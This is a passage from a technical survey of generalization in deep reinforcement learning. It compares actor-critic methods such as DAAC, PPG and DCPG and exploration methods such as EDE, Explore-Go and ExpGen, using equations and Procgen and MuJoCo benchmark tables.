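$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta) = J_\pi(\theta) + \alpha_s S_\pi(\theta) - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat A_t)^2\big]$$

and the value network, with its own weights φ, minimizes

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big]$$

Here *V̂*<sub>t</sub> is the discounted reward the agent earned from step *t* onward. The advantage target *Â*<sub>t</sub> comes from the value network:

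$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\big[r_k + \gamma V_\phi(s_{k+1}) - V_\phi(s_k)\big]$$

The expression in brackets measures how much better a step went than the value network predicted, and λ = 0.95 reduces the weight of later steps. The weight α<sub>a</sub> on the advantage error was 0.25. Training used one pass over each batch of experience for the policy network and nine for the value network.

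IDAAC (Invariant DAAC) also tries to remove information about time from the policy's features. A further network, the discriminator, receives the features *f*<sub>i</sub> and *f*<sub>j</sub> of two screens from the same episode and learns to guess which came first. Its output *D* is the probability it gives to screen *i*. The policy's encoder learns to make the discriminator unsure by minimizing

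$$L_E(\theta) = -\tfrac12 \log D(f_i,f_j) - \tfrac12 \log\big(1 - D(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

This loss is lowest at *D* = ½, when the features don't reveal the order. The full objective is *J*<sub>DAAC</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>*L*<sub>E</sub>, with α<sub>i</sub> = 0.001. The loss could remove useful information if the right action depends on how much of the episode has passed. Raileanu and Fergus expect the loss to help most when the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length.

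They ran the usual easy Procgen test ten times per game and scaled the scores so that PPO's was 100. On new levels, DAAC scored 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7. Each had a standard deviation of about 6, so IDAAC's adversarial loss made no clear difference to the average. PPG, the algorithm from *Phasic Policy Gradient*, scored 152.2. On the training levels, PPG scored highest of the three, with 144.5 against 131.0 for DAAC and 132.2 for IDAAC, although the text of the paper that introduced DAAC and IDAAC describes them as better on both sets of levels.

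Most of DAAC's test lead over PPG came from BigFish, where it scored 17.8 to PPG's 11.2, and Plunder, where it scored 20.7 to PPG's 14.3. On the other 14 games, both methods beat PPO by about 30%, according to a rough calculation from the average scores.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested two altered versions of DAAC, with five runs each. DVAC keeps the separate networks but has the policy network predict values. AAC uses one shared network that predicts both values and advantages. DAAC beat both in most games, with little difference in CaveFlyer and Maze. The comparison with DVAC is more useful because the two methods differ only in what the policy network predicts. But DAAC also did better on the training levels, so some of its advantage may come from faster learning rather than less overfitting.

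DAAC and IDAAC also beat PPO and PPG on three simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC for an agent that selects optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

PPG is an awkward case for this explanation because it has separate networks but deliberately passes value information to the policy. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy and value networks train separately on 32 successive batches of new experience. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network makes six passes over all the stored data to minimize

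$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\theta}(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

*V*<sub>θ</sub> is an extra value output on the policy network, used only to improve the network's features. The divergence term keeps the action probabilities close to their values before the phase began.

PPG scored far above PPO on new levels, so value information does not always harm generalization. Cobbe and colleagues explain PPG's faster learning in other ways. When one network learns the policy and the value function at once, the updates for one can interfere with the other. The value function also benefits from more passes over the same data, while the policy needs only one.

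"Phasic Policy Gradient" (PPG) also tested a version with a single network, in which the value error could change the shared features only during the auxiliary phase. It learned almost as fast as the version with two networks. PPG did worse when the auxiliary phase came too often. So for learning speed, at least, the timing of the value updates seems to matter more than having separate networks. These experiments didn't measure performance on held-out levels.

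### The delayed critic

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) carried this idea further and did test agents on new levels. Its method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), returns to one shared encoder. During the policy phase, a penalty keeps the value estimates close to their old values. The value function learns from new returns only in the auxiliary phase, when it has much more data.

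Moon and colleagues also reran the earlier methods. The table gives scores with PPO set to 100. (PPO's training and test scores each count as 100, so the difference between two columns is not a generalization gap.)

| Method | Training, Raileanu and Fergus | New levels, Raileanu and Fergus | Training, Moon and colleagues | New levels, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
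| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |
| DCPG | – | – | 148.9 | 184.5 |

In the rerun, PPG scored higher than DAAC, reversing the original order. Moon and colleagues say they could reproduce DAAC's published scores only by choosing some settings separately for each game, while Raileanu and Fergus say they used one set for all games. Both papers list the same values for DAAC's main settings, so it is unclear why the results differ. DAAC's score in Plunder dropped from 20.7 to 5.6, close to ordinary PPO, and PPG's score in Climber rose from 2.8 to 8.1. DAAC still beat PPO in the rerun, but its originally reported lead over PPG is not reliable.

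DCPG's score is evidence that sharing an encoder is not itself the problem. In another version, a separate value network, updated without delay, calculated the advantages, while the delayed value function only shaped the policy's features. That version scored 174.4, lower than DCPG but higher than PPG, so the delay seems to produce better features for the policy.

Moon and colleagues argue that the delay works by keeping the value function from memorizing. They measured this with stiffness, the similarity between the weight changes that two states call for:

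$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{\nabla L_V(s)\cdot\nabla L_V(s')}{\|\nabla L_V(s)\|\,\|\nabla L_V(s')\|}$$

If the stiffness ρ between two states is near 1, an update that improves the value estimate for one also improves the estimate for the other. If it is near 0, the network is learning about the two states almost independently, which suggests memorization. PPG's average stiffness fell in most games as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG at every number of levels in 12 of the 16 games.

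The fall could have a simpler cause than memorization. With more levels, a random pair of states is more likely to come from different levels, and such states may need different updates even if the network memorizes nothing. This objection applies less to the comparison between DCPG and PPG, because both trained on the same number of levels.

The stiffness result also seems to conflict with Raileanu and Fergus's finding that value estimates become less specific to each level as the number of levels grows. But their smallest training set had 200 levels, as many as the largest set in the stiffness experiments. Memorization might increase with the number of levels until there are too many for the network to store, and then decrease.

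In separate tests, Moon and colleagues tried two simpler restrictions on the value function: lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and penalizing large estimates. Each raised PPG's training and test scores by about 10 points, so these methods improved learning in general and didn't just narrow the gap between the two scores.

(Level memorization is different from a critic overfitting to stored experience within one environment, which Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* by measuring the critic's prediction error on held-out transitions.)

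### What the two networks encode about the level

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the mutual information *I(Z; L)* between a network's features *Z* and the level's identity *L*. When they gave PPO separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, the mutual information was 20% lower in the actor and 35% higher in the critic than in a shared encoder, as Raileanu and Fergus's argument predicts.

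An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line illustrates the difference between what the actor and the critic need. The actor needs only enough information to decide whether to accept or reject the current part. The critic needs the number of parts left, which varies between levels. Even an ideal actor may encode a little information about the level, because some levels have more defective parts and so require it to reject parts more often.

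Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on the generalization gap. With *N* training levels, actor features *Z*<sub>A</sub> and values between −*D*/2 and *D*/2,

$$\text{Gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{N}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, so *D* = 20, and the agent has 200 training levels. If the features identify every level perfectly, *I* is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the gap can be at most 4.6 points. Reducing the information by 20% lowers the limit only to 4.1. The real gap may be well below either number, so the measured drop in the actor's level information isn't enough to determine how much generalization improved.

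In their experiments, PPO with separate networks did better than shared PPO on both training and new levels, and it also beat a shared network with four times as many weights. This contradicts the earlier result of Cobbe and colleagues, and it is not clear why.

Other results complicate the case for DAAC. Adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference to performance. PPG's auxiliary phase increased the actor's level information, yet PPG generalized better than PPO, so a high *I(Z; L)* is not enough to predict a low test score.

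Garcin and colleagues reconcile these findings by splitting value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\big]$$

The term *I(Z; V | L)* covers information about value that doesn't depend on recognizing the level, such as being close to a visible goal. The part in square brackets covers level-specific information, such as knowing that the black level is short. In experiments, passing value information to the actor helped only with large, varied batches of data, which should favor features that work across many levels. PPG and DCPG both use such batches, so this account explains their success better than a general rule against sharing value information.

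Using separate networks also doesn't fully isolate the actor from the critic. After the split, the actor's features contained 37% more information about value, even though the value error no longer trained them. The critic still affects where the agent goes, because it supplies the advantages that train the policy. The actor had not become better at extracting information about value, so Garcin and colleagues conclude that the agent was collecting observations that contained more of it.

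### Telling the critic which level it is in

If the critic needs to recognize the level, an experimenter can give it the level's index. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* tests this by giving the index to the critic during training but never to the actor.

The paper does so more because of the advantages than because of the features. The two levels from the earlier example are worth 8.18 and 4.48, and their shared estimate is 6.33. If the agent takes 40 steps instead of 20 in the short level, it earns 6.69. This is above 6.33, so training makes those poor moves more likely. In the long level, even the fastest route earns 1.85 less than the estimate, so training makes the right moves less likely. These errors cancel on average for a fixed policy, but each update changes the policy, so they can still slow learning. Using a separate estimate for each level removes the offset.

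The paper also reports scores on 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game. A critic that rescales its features for each training level raised the average normalized return there by 21.2%, and a critic with a separate output for each training level raised it by 40.8%. The actor received no extra information, so a policy can generalize better even when its critic is highly specific to the training levels.

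Another test used a simulated two-legged robot on 100 training terrains. Giving the index to the critic helped again, but giving it to the actor as well made returns collapse on both the training terrains and new ones. This fits the view that level identity helps the critic and harms the actor, but overfitting alone can't explain the collapse on the training terrains.

The Procgen scores are low even with the improved critic. The StarPilot score rose from 8.0 to 13.1 with separate outputs, but ordinary PPO scored about 25 in experiments by Raileanu and Fergus and by Moon and colleagues. The mix of easy and hard training levels may explain part of the difference. Greedy evaluation may also contribute, given Keshari's results in Miner, a game where agents in this study scored only 0.5 to 0.8. Some of the reported gain could therefore come from policies that favor one action more strongly. Testing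 the same networks with sampled actions would help settle this.

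## Exploration: how the states visited in training affect generalization

Besides its network and training levels, an agent's own behavior affects how well it generalizes, because it learns only about the states its actions lead to. Exploration means trying actions that the agent doesn't yet know are good. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration affects how well an agent does in new levels as well as how fast it learns the training levels. They first showed this in a task small enough that the agent needs no neural network.

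### A 5 × 5 grid and a table of values

In training, the agent always starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and the goal is the corner at the other end of the same row, four steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.04. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away, and nothing else changes. The shortest route gives a total reward of 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test. An episode stops after 250 steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal scores −10.

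The agent stores a Q-value for each action in each cell in a table. When it takes action *a* in cell *s*, earns *r* and arrives in cell *s′*, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the agent fails the test, the numbers in the table must be wrong, because there is no image to misread and no encoder that could pick up irrelevant features.

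Jiang and colleagues compared two exploration rules. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Under the other rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), it takes the action that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far, *N(s, a)* is how often the agent has taken that action in that cell, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. At step 10,000 with *c* = 45, the best setting in the experiment, an action the agent has tried 100 times gets a bonus of 13.7, and one it has tried 900 times gets 4.6. No reward in the grid is large enough to make up that difference, so the agent keeps returning to neglected actions.

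Both rules soon produced the best possible return in training. Over 100 runs, the UCB agents also found the best route in the test almost every time, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and their results varied widely.

This happens because each update changes only the entry for the action just taken and moves information about the goal back one cell at a time. Once an ε-greedy agent has found the direct route, it keeps returning to that row, so cells on the far side of the grid get few updates. During the test, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If those actions wrongly lead from each of two neighboring cells to the other, the agent moves back and forth until time runs out.

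Jiang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of steps an agent needs to learn accurate values everywhere is inversely proportional to how often it visits the rarest pair of cell and action. If that pair comes up once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100, learning could take about 100 times as long.

More random actions didn't solve the problem. The best ε was 0.9, the highest value in the experiment, and the agents still fell far short of UCB. Part of the shortfall may come from the learning rate α, which shrinks as 0.05/√*t* and is only 0.0005 by step 10,000, so late visits to a cell hardly change its values. (UCB agents used the same learning rate.)

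Learning from whole episodes also helped. Policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly, and Sarsa(λ) both learn this way, so one success updates every cell along the route. Without any bonus for rare actions, both did better than ε-greedy Q-learning, though not as well as UCB.

The results were similar in a further test on a 7 × 7 grid, where the start stayed the same but wind sometimes blew the agent off course.

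### EDE: exploring where more data would help

Procgen has far too many screens for a table of counts, so Jiang and colleagues developed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which replaces the counts with an estimate of the agent's uncertainty.

An agent can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so visiting a state more often reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the agent collects. In Ninja, for example, the opening screens don't show how far away the goal is, so returns there stay hard to predict. An agent that explored wherever returns were hard to predict would waste time on these screens.

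EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of one average. It represents the distribution by 200 quantiles, values that divide it into equally likely parts. EDE has five output heads on one shared encoder, each with its own starting weights and its own batches of data. If θ<sub>ij</sub> is head *i*'s estimate of quantile *j*, θ̄<sub>j</sub> is the average over the *M* heads, and *Q* is the average of θ̄<sub>j</sub> over the *N* quantiles, then

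$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar\theta_j - Q)^2$$

Disagreement between heads therefore counts as epistemic uncertainty, and spread within the average prediction counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 0 | 4 |
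| Screen B | 3 and 5 | 7 and 9 | 4 | 1 |

Both heads predict a return of 4 or 8 from screen A, so the agent has little more to learn by going there. Their predictions for screen B differ, and more visits should show which is right.

In Procgen, EDE chooses the action with the highest *Q* + *w*σ̂<sub>epi</sub>. It plays 64 copies of the game at once with different values of *w*, from about 0.5 to about 18, so it explores much more in some copies than in others.

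Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on the usual easy version of Procgen, with five runs per game. Its median normalized score on new levels was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its average was similar to IDAAC's. The table compares EDE with PPO in seven of the games.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | EDE, training | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
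| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The gains in BigFish and Dodgeball are very large, but Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on BigFish, which may have inflated its score there. In Heist and Miner, EDE scored below the random baseline that Keshari measured. Jiang and colleagues think these games, along with Maze and Chaser, need longer-term planning than methods based on Q-values can manage. Always choosing the action with the highest value may also trap the agent in repeated moves, as may have happened to Keshari's greedy agents.

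Comparisons with simpler versions support separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Adding a UCB bonus to ordinary DQN, whose ensemble can't separate them, worsened its performance, while adding an epistemic bonus to QR-DQN improved it.

EDE also did well in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Over ten runs of a million steps, it scored 11.7%. Rainbow, which used the same code apart from exploration, scored 4.3%, PPO scored 4.6%, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0%. However, Crafter has no fixed set of training levels to overfit, so these scores show faster learning but provide little evidence about a generalization gap.

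### How an agent's own habits narrow its data

As an agent improves, it repeats the same successful behavior and sees less of its environment. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how this can make an agent rely on a false cue, even in the environment where it trained. They call the problem policy confounding.

One example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that identifies the correct goal. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one and loses 0.1 per step. After the first step, it sees only its own position, but it has a memory that could store the signal.

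A trained agent no longer needs to remember. It goes along the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, so its position tells it which signal it saw. In general, the agent needs the signal *x*<sub>0</sub> and its location *l*<sub>t</sub> to predict its rewards. As long as it follows its usual policy π\*, the location is enough:

$$\Phi^*(s_t) = (x_0,\, l_t), \qquad \Phi^{\pi^*}(s_t) = l_t$$

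Here Φ is the information a network has to keep about the state. The shortcut on the right doesn't hurt performance in training, because the agent never visits the states where the shortcut would fail.

Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in this maze and then added ice in the middle, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. Average return over ten trials clearly fell, because agents that slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. The ice changes the rules, but an agent could also have crossed between the paths in the original maze.

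In CoinRun, the level generator put the coin at the far right, but in the icy maze, only the agent's own behavior links the upper path to the green goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which studies how the advantage function affects this problem, also counts the Sonic timer and the memorized Atari sequences as examples.

### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested the effect of such habits without changing the environment. One trained agent controlled a simulated robot for the first part of an episode, and then another took over.

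They used four MuJoCo robots and trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each robot, 160 agents in total. Every agent played 200 episodes. The researchers kept the 100 episodes with the highest returns and took five states from each. All the other agents for that robot then had to continue from those states, and an agent failed if the robot fell.

Some states in the middle of an episode might be impossible to recover from. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured how often the agent that produced a state failed when it continued from there itself. In the table, the first figure in each pair is that failure rate, in percent. The second is the failure rate when the agent taking over had trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed. (TD3 is another algorithm popular in robotics.)

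| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9, 38.0 | 0.6, 60.5 | 3.9, 81.6 |
| Walker | 0.8, 26.9 | 0.3, 36.9 | 0.0, 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.4, 32.6 | 0.5, 19.8 | 0.9, 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.6, 2.7 | 1.1, 10.0 | 1.0, 3.5 |

When a PPO agent took over the humanoid from another agent, it fell about four times out of five, although the previous agent could nearly always have carried on. Individual agents differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 34 points for SAC on the humanoid. The ant rarely failed, because a four-legged robot seldom falls over.

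The fourth group of agents, trained to cope with disturbed observations, also failed often, in about three-quarters of handovers between walker agents. Robustness to small disturbances therefore did not reliably enable them to start from another agent's gait.

Lan and colleagues watched the humanoids to find out why they fell. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in one fixed posture, and the postures differed between agents. After a handover, an agent had to move the robot into its own posture without losing balance, which it had never practised. On a two-dimensional map of the states that six humanoid agents visited, the agents hardly overlapped. (Maps of this kind can exaggerate the distance between groups, so the failure rates are better evidence.)

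This agrees with the results for robots that started in unfamiliar poses and for Amidar agents that failed in legal positions off their usual path. In the relay test, moreover, an equally well-trained agent was running normally in the unfamiliar states.

SAC's Q-values partly predicted failure. When one SAC agent started from another's states on the humanoid, its Q-values averaged 103 where it then fell and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 in its own states. The ranges overlap, though, so a low Q-value doesn't reliably predict a fall.

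Agents failed considerably less often when they started some training episodes in states that other agents had visited, which made their training more varied. The improvement grew with the number of other agents. Since training those agents takes substantial resources, Lan and colleagues also developed Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which resets the simulator to states that the agent itself visited earlier in training. They report that it cut SAC's failure rate by more than a factor of three in most settings, with no extra steps in the environment. The method requires a simulator that can be reset to a stored state, and a real robot can't be reset this way.

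### Reachable and unreachable test states

In the 5 × 5 grid and the relay test, the agent could have visited the test states during training, so an agent that memorized the right action in every possible state would do perfectly. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call such states reachable and point out that "generalization" may not be the best word for succeeding in them.

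A state is unreachable if no sequence of actions in the training levels leads to it. For instance, no action in the training levels could produce a background color that appears only in a new level. The researchers treat all Procgen test levels as unreachable. They give a reason why visiting more of the training levels might still help in these test levels, although the benefit isn't obvious.

Their example is a grid shaped like a cross, with the goal in the center. Each of the four training levels has its own background color and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. If the agent always takes the shortest route, it only moves down when the background is one color and left when it is another, so it can pick its action from the color alone. The grid lets the agent move directly from the end of one arm to the next. If it explores all four arms in every level, it needs every direction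 with every color, so color no longer predicts the right move. An agent that has learned to ignore the four training colors is more likely to ignore a new one.

Their method, Explore-Go, adds a phase of pure exploration to the start of each training episode. It works as follows:

1. Draw a number of steps at random between 0 and a maximum *K*.
2. Let an exploring agent, which ignores the game's rewards, act for that many steps.
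3. Let the PPO agent take over and play the rest of the episode as usual.
4. Train PPO only on the steps it played itself.

In the cross, exploration consisted of up to eight random moves. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO learned the four training levels almost perfectly but often failed when the background had a new color. Agents with Explore-Go learned more slowly, reached a similar training score and did significantly better with new colors.

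Random moves don't lead far in Procgen, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a separate agent to explore, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. They set *K* to 200. On new levels, they found no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. Scores appeared slightly better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja. With five runs per game, this split is hard to distinguish from no effect.

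Weltevrede and colleagues suspect the exploring agent was poor. In the three games where results seemed to improve, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can reach a new situation just by waiting. Explore-Go also gives PPO less data, because the exploration steps count toward the total but aren't used to train it. The PPO agents in the 2025 Four Rooms experiment also trained after an exploration phase and still did worse on new levels.

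### Exploring during the test

An agent can also explore after training, when it meets a new level. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman and colleagues first tested what an agent can memorize when it sees only its own position. They hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze and used PPO to train an agent with memory on 128 mazes.

The agent reached the goal in about 85% of its training mazes. On new mazes, it never did better at any point in training than the random policy it started with. The agent could tell which training maze it was in by trying to move and remembering where it got stuck, and then follow the route it had learned for that maze.

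This is a problem for methods such as IDAAC that try to filter out level-specific details. The image of the hidden maze contains almost no such details, yet the agent still overfitted severely. The case is artificial, since a player normally sees the walls, but it shows that an agent's own history can be enough to identify a level.

Zisselman and colleagues then trained agents to explore mazes instead of solving them. At each step, the agent earned

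$$r_t = \log \big\| s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \big\|$$

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is a shrunken version of the screen and *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>k-NN</sup> is its *k*th most similar earlier screen in the episode, with *k* = 2. The reward is high if the agent is somewhere it hasn't just been. In Maze, the agent learned to visit every corridor and to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode.

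Exploring carried over to new levels much better than solving the game did. After training on 200 levels of Maze, the exploring agent's return fell by 1.7% on new levels (7.7% in a smaller set of runs), while an ordinary agent's fell by 38.8%. In Jumper, their returns fell by 8.5% and 27.5%, respectively. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an exploring agent has less to memorize because it learns nothing about where the rewards are.

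ExpGen trains ten networks on the game's own rewards and uses the exploring agent as a fallback. At each step in a new level, every network picks an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the exploring agent takes over for a short, random number of steps to try to reach a place where the networks agree. The random length keeps the networks and the exploring agent from undoing each other's moves forever.

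LEEP also relies on disagreement between networks, but it acts more randomly when they disagree, which is a slow way to explore a maze. The table gives average returns after training on 200 easy levels, with ten runs per game. Reaching the goal is worth 10 points in both games, so a return of 8.3 means the agent reached it in 83% of levels.

| Method | Maze, training | Maze, new levels | Heist, training | Heist, new levels |
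|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 9.6 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 |

ExpGen tripled PPO's score on new levels of Heist, where EDE had failed. PPO still scored about 2.5 on those levels after training for twice as long, so too little training doesn't explain the difference.

In other games, ExpGen made less difference. In BigFish, it raised PPO's score only from 2.9 to 6.0. In Leaper, it scored 4.0 and LEEP scored 4.4, so the paper's claim that ExpGen beats LEEP in every game is true there only when ExpGen uses IDAAC for its ten networks. Zisselman and colleagues also chose separately for each game how many networks had to agree. In CoinRun, StarPilot and three other games, the number was one, so the exploring agent should never have taken over.

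The method also assumes that the agent can explore safely. Zisselman and colleagues note that a wrong action can be disastrous in some settings and suggest adding a check that rules out dangerous actions.

### Does exploration only improve training?

Exploration might help on new levels simply because it makes agents better at the training levels. Jiang and colleagues considered this explanation and compared seven earlier algorithms. In many Procgen games, the algorithms with higher training scores also had higher test scores, and the two scores were nearly equal. For those games, anything that speeds up learning should improve the test score too.

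EDE's Procgen results fit this explanation well. In BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where it did best on new levels, its training scores were also far above PPO's. In Heist, the two had nearly equal training scores, and EDE did worse on new levels. But EDE and PPO differ in much more than exploration, so this comparison can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change exploration while keeping training performance about the same. In the 5 × 5 grid, both exploration rules led to the best possible return in training, and only the test results differed. In simulated robots, Self-Trajectory Augmentation reduced SAC's failures after a handover without changing its ordinary performance. Better training scores therefore can't explain either improvement. But both experiments tested agents on reachable states, where it is least surprising that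 visiting more states helps.

The best evidence about unreachable states comes from the cross-shaped grid, where the two kinds of agents had similar training scores but performed differently with new colors. Weltevrede and colleagues designed the grid so that color would mislead an agent that didn't explore. Their Procgen results don't clearly show the same effect.

Zisselman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in Maze, but it concerns exploration during testing. Whenever ExpGen's ten networks disagreed, they had it take random actions instead of using its exploring agent. The training score fell only from 9.6 to 9.3, but the score on new levels fell from 8.2 to 6.2. How an agent explores a new maze therefore matters even when its training score is nearly perfect. It is less certain whether wider exploration during training similarly helps on new Procgen levels. Comparing EDE with QR-DQN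 at equal training scores would test this more directly.
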